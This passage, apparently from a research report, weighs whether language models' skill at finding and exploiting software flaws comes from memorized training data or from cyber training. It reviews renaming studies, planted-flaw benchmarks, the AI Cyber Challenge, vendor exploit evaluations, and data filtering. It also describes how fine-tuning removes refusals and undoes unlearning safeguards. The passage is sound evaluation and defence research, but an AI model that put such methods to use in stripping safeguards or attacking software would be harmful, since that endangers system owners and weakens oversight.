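|---|---|---|
| Language and similar code | Still helps | Still helps |
| The program's own source | Harder to recognize | Still helps, except with the planted lines |
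| Record of the flaw | Harder to match to the code | Absent |
| General security writing | Still helps | Still helps |

### Measuring the effect of small changes

In *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), Djiré, Barr and colleagues tested eight open code models, with 7 to 33 billion weights, on 19 benchmarks. The tasks included writing code, repairing bugs and judging whether code contains a vulnerability. When a task supplied code, the researchers gave random names to more and more of its variables. When it supplied only a written request, they paraphrased the request more and more heavily. They used five levels of change and collected three answers at each level.

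The researchers expected a model's performance to collapse suddenly on material it had memorized and to decline gradually on material it understood. To illustrate this, they had GPT-4o complete a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC text while they altered the input. Its performance fell abruptly on the poem and gradually on the BBC text, which was too new to have been in its training data.

Their measure, called sensitivity, is the largest drop in a model's average score from one level of change to the next. If s₀ is the average score on the original and s₁ to s₅ are the scores at the five levels, then

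sensitivity = max(s₀ − s₁, s₁ − s₂, s₂ − s₃, s₃ − s₄, s₄ − s₅)

This version follows the paper's algorithm. The printed equation uses each answer's distance from the correct answer instead of its score, so it would measure the largest improvement if applied as written.

Three invented models show how the measure behaves:

| Model | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
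| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

Models A and B both lose 0.55 in total, but only A loses most of it at once, which Djiré and colleagues would take as a sign of memorization. Model C has the lowest sensitivity of the three, but if the task is a yes-or-no question with equal numbers of each answer, C did no better than guessing even before the code was changed.

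### The low scores on CVEFixes

CVEFixes is a public collection of code with CVE-listed vulnerabilities and the patches that fixed them. Researchers have often suspected that models were trained on it, but Djiré and colleagues found that all eight models had a sensitivity below 0.1 on CVEFixes. On the other five security benchmarks, sensitivity was mostly between 0.4 and 0.8, with some higher values. Djiré and colleagues concluded that the models may have learned general vulnerability patterns from data like CVEFixes instead of memorizing particular CVEs.

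Model C's results suggest another explanation, and the paper gives no starting scores on CVEFixes that would rule it out. Accuracy was low in other studies. In *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024), GPT-4's starting accuracy on C and C++ code from CVEFixes was 46%, 48% and 58% for three types of flaw, and GPT-3.5 reached 63% on a fourth. Guessing would score 50% if half the code was vulnerable. In *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (2025), a group of models including versions of CodeLlama averaged 36.7% accuracy with a basic prompt and 57.94% with the best one.

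Poor accuracy alone wouldn't produce low sensitivity, however, because low sensitivity requires steady answers. Djiré and colleagues calculated sensitivity separately for each piece of code, and a model that guessed at random would often switch from a right answer to a wrong one between levels. A model could give steady answers because it understands the code or because it labels nearly everything "vulnerable".

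Some models of this kind do label nearly all code vulnerable. *Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment* (Dozono, Gasiba and Stocco, 2024) tested six models on 378 pieces of code, including 147 from CVEFixes. Half of the 378 were vulnerable. With one prompt, CodeLlama-7B had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.52, so it also flagged about 90% of the safe code. New variable names could hardly have changed its answers. CodeLlama-13B, one of the eight models in the sensitivity study, was less extreme. Its precision and recall imply an accuracy of roughly 60% to 67%, depending on the prompt. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, so changes to the code could have made it less accurate.

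*From Lab to Reality* (2025) provides a more revealing test of whether four models could tell vulnerable code from the patched version of the same code. None of them got more than 6% of the pairs right. Tossing a coin for each version would get about 25% right, and giving the same answer to both would get none, so the models must have given the same answer to both versions in many pairs. One of the four was DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, the 16-billion-parameter model that Djiré and colleagues also used. If a model's answer doesn't change when a programmer removes the flaw, it probably won't change when a variable is renamed either.

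This explanation also has a weakness, because the same eight models were quite sensitive on the other security benchmarks, including one made up of vulnerable functions and their patches. If they gave fixed answers only on CVEFixes, something about that collection or how the researchers presented it must have caused those answers.

Djiré and colleagues raise a third possibility. If training data contains many near-copies of the same code, a model may memorize it well enough to tolerate small changes, yet be unable to handle code that is very different. People widely copy old CVEs and their patches, so the low sensitivity on CVEFixes is weak evidence for generalization. Publishing the starting scores, and how often each model answered "vulnerable", would show whether fixed answers caused the low sensitivity. Distinguishing general knowledge from robust memorization would require larger changes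 to the code.

High sensitivity is also ambiguous. Djiré and colleagues note that it can come from gaps in a model's knowledge, if the model understands the original code but not the altered version. The best way to check the measure is with a model whose training data is known. StarCoder2's training data included two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. Its sensitivity on APPS was about 0.8, far above that of the other models, but its sensitivity on CodeContest did not stand out. The measure can therefore detect exposure but can also miss it.

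### Renamed teaching exercises

Jin, Fu and Li (2025), in *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, applied the same idea to exploits. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three small open models, each with at most 8 billion weights, to attack five programs from SEED Labs, a public collection of security exercises for students. Each program came in two versions, both without explanatory comments. The "refactored" version differed only in that its names were replaced with labels such as var1 and function1.

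Another copy of GPT-4o reviewed each answer and prompted the model to improve it, for up to 15 rounds. Jin and colleagues then compared the final exploit with their own solution and counted the errors that would stop it from working. Some models succeeded on two of the five original programs, but none succeeded on any of the renamed ones. GPT-4o came close, usually making one or two errors per attempt.

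Jin and colleagues give two possible reasons. The models may have trained on the SEED Labs materials, or they may need meaningful names to understand a program. The best evidence for the first is that Dolphin-Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, did best on the original programs, ahead of GPT-4o, but made many more errors on the renamed ones. A small model is unlikely to beat a much larger one by reasoning better, so Dolphin-Mistral may well have remembered the exercises.

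The second explanation is also plausible, because a reader can guess what a function does from a name such as "copy_input" but not from "function3". Some errors probably had nothing to do with either explanation. In one exercise, every attempt got the same size calculation wrong, which Jin and colleagues suggest may reflect poor arithmetic.

The results are also fragile. There seems to have been only one final answer per model for each version of a program, or 25 for each set. A single error makes an exploit fail, so a small increase in errors can turn a success into a failure.

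Researchers could separate memory from difficulty by renaming a second set of exercises, written after the models' cutoffs. New names should make both sets harder to read, but they can interfere with memory only on the old set. So

effect of memory ≈ fall on the old exercises − fall on the new exercises

Chen and colleagues ran this kind of control for ordinary programming, and disguising their new tasks did not lower the success rate. Nobody seems to have run one for exploits.

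### Newer agents and heavier disguises

Models have improved a lot since Jin and colleagues' study, and renaming alone now makes little difference on easy challenges. In *Capture the Flags* (2026), Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues tested nine models released between June and December 2025, some at two reasoning settings. The models worked as agents and could run code. The researchers took 16 Python challenges from two public collections and wrote a tool that produced 23 altered versions of each. None of the alterations changed what the program did, so the original solution still worked.

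| Change to the program | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Misleading comments | 97.0% |
| Redundant conditions | 95.1% |
| Redundant functions | 94.3% |
| Redundant loops | 88.5% |
| Comments and all three kinds of redundant code | 64.0% |
| The same, with new names | 55.7% |
| Commercial-style scrambling of the whole program | 28.4% |

Each figure comes from 1,040 attempts. New names alone lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, but when the program was also full of redundant code, they lowered it by about eight points, from 64.0% to 55.7%. The 90% confidence intervals for those two rates overlap slightly, so the size of the second effect is uncertain. A larger effect would make sense, though, because meaningful names help a reader tell the real code from the redundant code.

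In 97.9% of all failures, the agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens. It rarely failed by using up its guesses on wrong answers. Agents also made nearly twice as many tool calls on the programs with combined changes as on the originals. Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the changes made the agents work harder and did not usually cause errors of reasoning. This fits the view that the changes added difficulty, but it doesn't rule out a role for memory, because an agent that no longer recognizes a familiar program also has to do more work and may run out of tokens.

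The small effect of renaming is also limited evidence. Honarvar and colleagues chose challenges that earlier models could already solve reliably, and three of them required little more than running a supplied script. On harder problems, an agent might have less capacity to spare for unfamiliar names. They also altered only the code, so a model that had read a published solution could still have recognized the challenge from its description and used the same approach. The result therefore shows that agents didn't need the exact code they might have seen in training, but it doesn't show that they had to work out the solution themselves.

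### New flaws planted in Nginx

Planting a new flaw removes this last problem, because no published solution exists. *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) used a copy of Nginx, one of the most widely used web servers, with 14 planted flaws. The flaws came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The organizers had also rewritten the copy's change history so that the notes on past changes would not reveal the flaws.

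For each flaw, a model received the vulnerable files, the small test program that feeds the model's input to Nginx, and the type of memory error to trigger. It had up to 15 attempts, with feedback from the test after each failure. It succeeded if its input triggered that error, so the benchmark measures proofs of concept, not complete exploits.

| Model | Flaws triggered, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 13 |
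| o3-mini | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 |
| o1 | 9 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 6 |
| GPT-4o (both versions) | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 |
| o1-mini | 1 |

Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the models can't have trained on the flaws, because the organizers had only recently released them. This is convincing for o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, a month after the competition's semifinal. It is less convincing for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data runs to October 2024. But o1-preview had the best result, which shows that a model from 2024 could trigger flaws in a large program without having trained on any record of them.

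The models had probably still trained on Nginx's source code and on a great deal of writing about the protocols it uses. As in the Teamscale test, the researchers gave the models the right files, so they didn't have to search the codebase.

Familiarity can help a model more with planted flaws than it would in a real attack. A model that has memorized the original Nginx code might detect lines that were added to it, whereas a natural flaw is part of the code it memorized. Familiarity can also mislead a model. One planted flaw depended on a non-standard option for reading data in reverse, and most models failed to work out from the code how to use it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the right part of the request and asked for the data in reverse, but it requested a page that didn't exist.

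### The AI Cyber Challenge

The competition itself tested systems that combined language models with fuzzing and other conventional tools. In the semifinal, competitors found 22 planted flaws and one real flaw in SQLite3, a widely used database (DARPA, 2024). The seven best teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. They found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The share of flaws found rose from 37% in the semifinal to 86% in the final.

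*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the final using the competition's database and the teams' code. The 63 flaws were in open-source projects such as curl, Wireshark and systemd. To avoid contamination, the organizers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, and added a few real flaws that nobody had reported. The final therefore mainly tested whether the systems could find new flaws that resembled earlier ones.

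The 86% overstates what language models contributed. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer, with no language model, on the same programs for up to six hours at a time, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws.

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fuzzing could find the flaw | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the competitors' systems found it | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
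| All flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |

The 22 flaws in the second row are the best evidence of the models' skill. Zhang and colleagues credit their discovery mainly to language models, partly because one team found several of them using only language models and parallel fuzzing. Triggering many of these flaws required an input in a complicated format, or one that passed a series of checks. Random changes would almost never produce such an input, but a model could work out the requirements by reading the code.

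For 15 of the 22 flaws, however, the systems were told which lines had recently changed, and the flaw was in or near those lines. This is a realistic task, since companies often check new code before releasing it, but it means the systems found only seven of these harder flaws by searching a whole project. The organizers had also labelled a few planted flaws with the word "flag", as in a hacking contest, which made them easy to recognize as artificial.

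Some of the misses are also weak evidence of what the models can do. Two of the leading systems stopped working partway through the final, and others ran out of disk space on Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. Team Atlanta won largely because its system kept running, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability and accuracy decided the ranking.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in 10 projects. Every team found at least one. These flaws were not artificial, but the projects were public, so the models could have seen their code in training. The teams' preparations were another source of familiarity, because five of the seven collected sample inputs from public sources before the final to give their fuzzers a head start.

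The final can't be used to compare success rates on famous and obscure projects. The organizers included several lesser-known programs for handling medical data, but they planted no flaws in them. HonestCyberEval doesn't allow this comparison either, because it uses only Nginx.

A researcher could test whether knowing the surrounding code helps an agent by planting the same flaw in a famous program and a private one. For example, the researcher could write a faulty function for reading file headers and add it to both Fernpack and a company's private library of similar size. The flaw would be equally new in both, so a higher success rate on Fernpack would suggest that knowing the surrounding code helps. The researcher could also add the function to a copy of Fernpack with the names in its code changed. If the success rate on that copy fell to the level of the private library, the agent had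 probably needed the original names to use its knowledge of Fernpack, although the new names could also have lowered the rate by making the code harder to read.

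## Whether security training matters more than exposure

The exposure view and the variant argument concern what was in a model's training data, while a third view concerns what the model has practised. It holds that a model that programs well can already find flaws, because finding them resembles debugging. Building an exploit is much less like ordinary programming, so on this view a model gets better at it mainly through cyber training.

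Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning trains a model through practice. In this common method, the model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Exploits suit this method because a computer can check whether an attack worked. A model could get better at exploiting software in general without ever seeing the program it will later attack.

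Suppose two models program equally well but only one has had cyber training. If the practice view is right, both should find the flaw in Fernpack about equally often, but the trained model should exploit it far more often. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Mythos 5 roughly fit this pattern. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, Anthropic says the gap between them is deliberate because it avoided training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. But it isn't clear that Mythos 5 was trained on such tasks.

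### Four tests on widely used software

Anthropic switched off its safeguards and ran several of its models on four tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. The targets are widely used open-source programs, so the models probably differ little in their exposure to the source code.

OSS-Fuzz, an Anthropic test named after Google's fuzzing service, is the only one of the four tests in which the model has to find a flaw. It has about 830 starting points across 228 projects. Each starting point is a place where a fuzzer feeds data into a program. The model gets a fully patched copy of the program and no hint about what might be wrong, although Anthropic uses only starting points with known crashing inputs. Scores run from 0.2 for a crash to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next. Anthropic counts a 1.0 as a complete exploit, but in its system card for Opus 4.8 it called that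 score only a path to a working exploit.

In the Firefox 147 test, a model starts from crashes that Opus 4.6 found in that version of the browser. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories, and the model gets five attempts at each, or 250 in all. It has to work out which crashes are useful and build an exploit that copies a secret file. It gets half marks for controlling a processor register, one of the small stores of data that the processor works from.

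On ExploitBench, the test on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Anthropic ran the model five times per flaw in each of two modes, for a total of 410 runs. In one mode, the model received an automatic prompt to keep trying if it stopped early without a full exploit.

Of the 869 known flaws in ExploitGym, 502 are in ordinary applications, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model has two or six hours to write each exploit, and an AI judge checks that the exploit uses the intended flaw. In Anthropic's tests, the same model wrote and judged the exploit, which is a weakness if models tend to approve their own work.

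### Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company chose not to train Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on cyber tasks. The table gives their results alongside those of Mythos 5, which Anthropic released six weeks before Opus 5.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
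| Firefox 147, at least half marks | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |

Anthropic's Mythos 5 system card reports that Opus 4.8 had some success on 61.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets, but that figure is probably the failure rate. The Opus 4.8 card gives 61.5% as the share of targets where the model failed, and the Opus 5 card gives 38.5% as the share where it succeeded.

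Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 on every measure, although neither had deliberate cyber training. It succeeded on twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets and produced 99 full exploits on ExploitBench, compared with two for Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes the improvement to general gains in capability, which is plausible because Opus 5 also more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering. Sonnet 5, a weaker model that Anthropic says also had no targeted cyber training, produced no full exploits on ExploitBench.

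Greater exposure probably explains little of the rise on OSS-Fuzz, because the copies were fully patched, so records of old flaws would have been of limited use. It could explain more of the rise on the Firefox and V8 tests, since Opus 5 may have trained on records of those flaws.

Opus 5 still trailed Mythos 5 at exploitation. The two had some success on almost the same share of OSS-Fuzz targets, but Mythos 5 produced 13 complete exploits and Opus 5 only four. These are small numbers. If the models were equally good, each of the 17 exploits would be as likely to come from one as from the other, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would be

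2 × (1 + 17 + 136 + 680 + 2,380) / 2¹⁷ ≈ 0.049

That is just under the usual 5% threshold, and it was calculated as if the targets were independent, although many belong to the same projects. The Firefox result is firmer, with 221 full exploits against 131. Anthropic published its ExploitGym results only as a chart, and describes Opus 5 as a substantial improvement on Opus 4.8 that approaches Mythos 5 when both have two hours.

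### Whether finding has reached a ceiling

The near-tie on OSS-Fuzz may exaggerate how close the two models are at finding flaws. Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, had some success on 76.7% of targets. Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, had some success on 78.7%, slightly less than Mythos 5. Complete exploits rose from 12 with Mythos Preview to 13 with Mythos 5 and 17 with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 98.0% of its Firefox attempts and in 222 of its 410 ExploitBench runs.

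So exploitation kept improving while the discovery rate stayed just below 80%. The models may be equally good at finding flaws, or the remaining fifth of the targets may be too hard for any of them, in which case the test would hide differences between the models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes a similar problem with early tests, which made Mythos Preview look close to GPT-5.5 because both scored near the maximum. Newer tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a large gap in exploit-building.

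The Firefox scores can't settle this, because the test gives the model the crashes at the start. It awards half marks for controlling a register, an early step in exploiting a flaw that somebody has already found. Anthropic nevertheless also cites the scores as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities.

### How Anthropic trained Mythos 5

In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic says it trained the model on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text or code that other models wrote). After pretraining, Anthropic trained the model further to follow Claude's constitution, its statement of how its models should act. Anthropic doesn't say, either in this description or in the introduction to the cyber tests, whether it trained the model on cyber tasks. It deliberately left such training out for Opus 5, which might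 suggest that Mythos 5 did have it, but that is only a guess.

More information is available about its predecessor, Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. If so, Mythos Preview is a useful comparison with Opus 5. The last column below shows what share of the attempts that earned at least half marks became full exploits.

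| Model | Deliberate cyber training | At least half marks, Firefox 147 | Full exploit | Share converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | No | 68.8% | 8.8% | 13% |
| Opus 5 | No | 87.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Mythos Preview | No | 86.8% | 70.8% | 82% |
| Mythos 5 | Not stated | 90.0% | 88.4% | 98% |

Opus 5 and Mythos Preview got at least half marks equally often, but Mythos Preview reached a full exploit much more often. The practice view predicts this pattern when one model has had cyber training and the other hasn't, but neither of these models had any. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is 36 points, and the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos Preview is about 18. Cyber training therefore can't explain about half of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. It might explain the rest, if Mythos 5 had such training.

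The other tests are less consistent. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos Preview produced 12 complete exploits and Opus 5 produced four. On ExploitBench, in the mode with encouragement, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 of the 16 achievements and Mythos Preview averaged 9.90. So a model without cyber training can match Mythos Preview at exploiting V8 and still do worse on Firefox.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The model started with access to the network and had to link a series of attacks to reach a set goal, such as stealing data. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI concluded that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

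On "The Last Ones", a company network, Opus 5 reached the goal in eight of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in six, a difference that could easily be chance. "Doing Life" is a similar network with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model completed all 23 steps. Opus 5 got furthest, to step 22, but completed fewer steps on average than either Mythos model. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview solved it in three of ten attempts. Neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 solved it, although Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5.

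These results suggest that the practice view does not hold for every security task, because Opus 5 attacked networks about as well as Mythos 5 without deliberate security training. But the ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an agent may get through them with little of the difficult work that OSS-Fuzz and Firefox require. Practice may therefore matter mainly for building new exploits. That narrower claim is hard to reconcile with CyScenarioBench, where Mythos 5 kept a clear lead even though the task is a whole operation.

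AISI's ranges also have no active defenders. AISI judged that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them, but AISI drew no strong conclusion about industrial systems.

### Other differences between the models

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in other ways besides any difference in cyber training. Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards. The lower price suggests Opus 5 may be a smaller model, though companies also set prices for commercial reasons.

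Mythos 5 may also be better at sustained work. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 started strongly on ExploitGym with a two-hour limit but fell behind Mythos 5 with six hours. A model that is better at staying on course over a long project would gain more from the extra hours, whereas a difference in cyber training alone would not obviously make the gap grow with time. Mythos 5 also remained stronger at long, autonomous research in biology, where practice at writing exploits would hardly help.

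However, Opus 5 beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, so it isn't weaker at every long task. Anthropic also found it comparable to or better than Mythos 5 on many general tests. If exploitation required only programming skill and persistence, we might expect a smaller gap on Firefox. Mythos 5 may have had relevant practice, or it may be better at some general skill that these programming tests don't measure.

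Opus 5 could also have learned about security indirectly. Its training data, like that of Mythos 5, included synthetic data from other models. If a model that was good at exploiting software wrote some of that data, Opus 5 could have picked up part of the skill without attempting any security tasks. Anthropic's description doesn't identify the models or the subjects they wrote about.

The boundary between coding and cyber training is also unclear. A model that practises repairing memory errors has to reproduce a crash and trace its cause, and both steps are useful to an attacker. Anthropic might reasonably class that as programming practice, so a model with "no deliberate cyber training" may still have had relevant practice.

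Opus 5 was still pretrained on public text from the internet, which presumably included security textbooks, CVE entries and published exploits. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 therefore shows that a model can get much better at exploitation without deliberate practice, but not whether it could do so without having read such material.

### An attempt to reduce cyber skill

Anthropic went further with Opus 4.7, the model before Opus 4.8. In the announcement reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning it tried to lower them while preserving other skills. Anthropic didn't explain the method or report a measured effect there.

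thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, summarized its cyber skill as similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Since Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 on a range of general tests, one might have expected its cyber scores to rise as well. The experiment may have cancelled out that rise. But general progress doesn't improve every skill equally, so the scores might have stayed level anyway.

In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 with the models on either side of it in ability, again without safeguards:

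| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 65.2% | 73.1% | 78.8% |
| Firefox 147, at least half marks | 8.8% | 35.2% | 68.8% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 0% | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench, average score out of 16 | 3.17 | 3.66 | 5.45 |

Anthropic's experiment, whatever it involved, left Opus 4.7 able to reproduce nearly three-quarters of the known flaws in CyberGym. The model was much worse at full exploits, which fits the practice view if the experiment mainly affected exploitation. But Sonnet 4.6 shows the same contrast, with 65.2% on CyberGym and no full Firefox exploits, so the two tests may just differ in difficulty.

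Opus 4.8 did better on every row, most clearly on Firefox. The improvement might be a recovery from the experiment or ordinary progress between models. The OSS-Fuzz results don't fit a simple recovery, because Anthropic found the two models roughly equal on those tests. Opus 4.7 scored 0.8 on three targets, while Opus 4.8 never got above 0.6.

To measure the experiment's effect, Anthropic would need a second version of Opus 4.7, trained the same way but without the experiment. Testing both versions on ordinary programming as well would show whether only security skills declined. If finding flaws is largely the same skill as debugging, it may be hard to weaken one without weakening the other. The effect of Anthropic's safeguards is easier to measure, because the company tested the same model with and without them. Blocking suspicious requests cut Opus 4.7's CyberGym score from 73.1% to 7.1%.

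### Specialized versions of one model

A specialized version of an existing model is a better test of practice, since both versions share most of their training. OpenAI built GPT-5.5-Cyber on top of GPT-5.5. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives the scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, reproducing known flaws | 81.8% | 85.6% | 3.8 |
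| ExploitGym, exploiting known flaws | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.55 |

The specialized model gained more than three times as many points at exploitation. Part of the contrast comes from the scale, since a model at 81.8% has little room to improve. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, partly correct for this. With p as the success rate before specialization and q as the rate after it,

odds ratio = [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

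This ratio is 5.94 / 4.49 ≈ 1.3 on CyberGym and 0.653 / 0.350 ≈ 1.9 on ExploitGym. Exploitation still improved more, as the practice view predicts.

But OpenAI may have changed the model's willingness as well as its skill. A refusal counts as a failure, and models probably refuse to write exploits more often than they refuse to reproduce crashes. Training a model to refuse less could therefore produce the same pattern without making it better at writing exploits. OpenAI wrote that it trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive and didn't mean it to be much more capable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*, the full version replaced that preview, and OpenAI calls it the most capable single model for finding and patching flaws. So the full version may well be more skilled, but the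 scores don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer refusals. Counting the refusals on each test would help separate the two effects.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose further training reportedly included data on vulnerability discovery, also did much better on ExploitGym than GLM-5.2. But Z.ai also improved the model in other ways, so that data may account for only part of the gain.

A higher score after cyber training also doesn't guarantee that the skill carries over to other software. ExploitGym is public, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic helped develop it, so a company could train a model on very similar tasks without copying any. Performance on new flaws is a better test of whether the skill carries over. GPT-6 Cyber's large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on Linux flaws is some evidence that practice matters, but GPT-6 Cyber also belongs to a newer generation, so the right comparison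 would be with the general version of GPT-6.

Training can also help a weak model find flaws, as it did for the small open model in the VULPO study. So the claim that training mainly helps exploitation may hold only for models that already program very well.

### Setting practice beside exposure

None of these tests varied both exposure and cyber training, so their effects are hard to rank. Ratios of success rates roughly indicate each effect's size. The first row below compares the five older models' average recall on public Java projects with their average recall on Teamscale, the private product.

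| Comparison | Higher result | Lower result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public v. private code, flaws found | 67% | 45% | 1.5 |
| Mythos 5 v. Opus 5, ExploitBench | 132 | 99 | 1.3 |
| Mythos 5 v. Opus 5, Firefox 147 | 88.4% | 52.4% | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5 v. Opus 5, OSS-Fuzz exploits | 13 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Opus 5 v. Opus 4.8, Firefox 147 | 52.4% | 8.8% | 6.0 |
| Opus 5 v. Opus 4.8, ExploitBench | 99 | 2 | 50 |

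The first ratio may reflect differences in difficulty as well as exposure, and the next three may have nothing to do with cyber training. Even at face value, these four ratios don't show that either exposure or cyber training matters more. The last two ratios are much larger and come from two models that both lacked deliberate cyber training, so general improvement from one model to the next seems to have mattered more than either exposure or cyber training.

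This has a practical consequence for the owner of a private program. An attacker's agent has to find a flaw and then exploit it, so

chance of a successful attack = chance of finding a flaw × chance of exploiting it once found

Suppose an agent finds flaws at the average rates in the Java study and exploits them at the Firefox rates, whether or not the code is familiar. With Opus 4.8's exploit rate, it would succeed against a familiar program in 0.67 × 0.088 ≈ 6% of attempts. With Opus 5's rate, it would succeed against an unfamiliar one in 0.45 × 0.524 ≈ 24%. These estimates combine results from different models, languages and tasks. The agent with Opus 5's rate would keep its advantage unless unfamiliar code also reduced its exploit rate to about a quarter of the Firefox rate.

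## What data filtering could and could not remove

A developer that wants a model to be worse at hacking can leave security tasks out of its training, as Anthropic did with Opus 5. It can also use data filtering to remove text about hacking that the model would otherwise have read. The developer scores every document for how closely it relates to the unwanted subject, deletes those above a threshold, and trains the model on the rest. A lower threshold removes more of the subject, but also more harmless text.

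Filtering appeals most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can screen requests, train the model to refuse some of them, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Someone who downloads a model can skip the screening and remove the refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training. Fine-tuning has also reversed most attempts to erase knowledge from a finished model, known as unlearning. If a model never learned a subject, fine-tuning has no knowledge to restore, so an attacker has to teach it the subject.

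The most detailed experiments removed biology and medicine. How much they say about hacking depends on how far security resembles those subjects.

### Removing documents about dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology text that could help someone make a weapon. A larger model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics, and a program searched the corpus for documents containing at least two of those terms. The strictest version of the filter deleted every document the search caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Another version used a small classifier to review some of the caught documents and keep the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

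The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a format in which the model never saw the choices side by side. In that format, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Their scores outside biology did not noticeably fall.

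O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on dangerous biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered model. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its own processing of dangerous material. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models no dangerous biology.

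The researchers acknowledge that this protection is modest in absolute terms. Each fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two processors. The researchers expect good data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing time, and note that WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its questions and documents.

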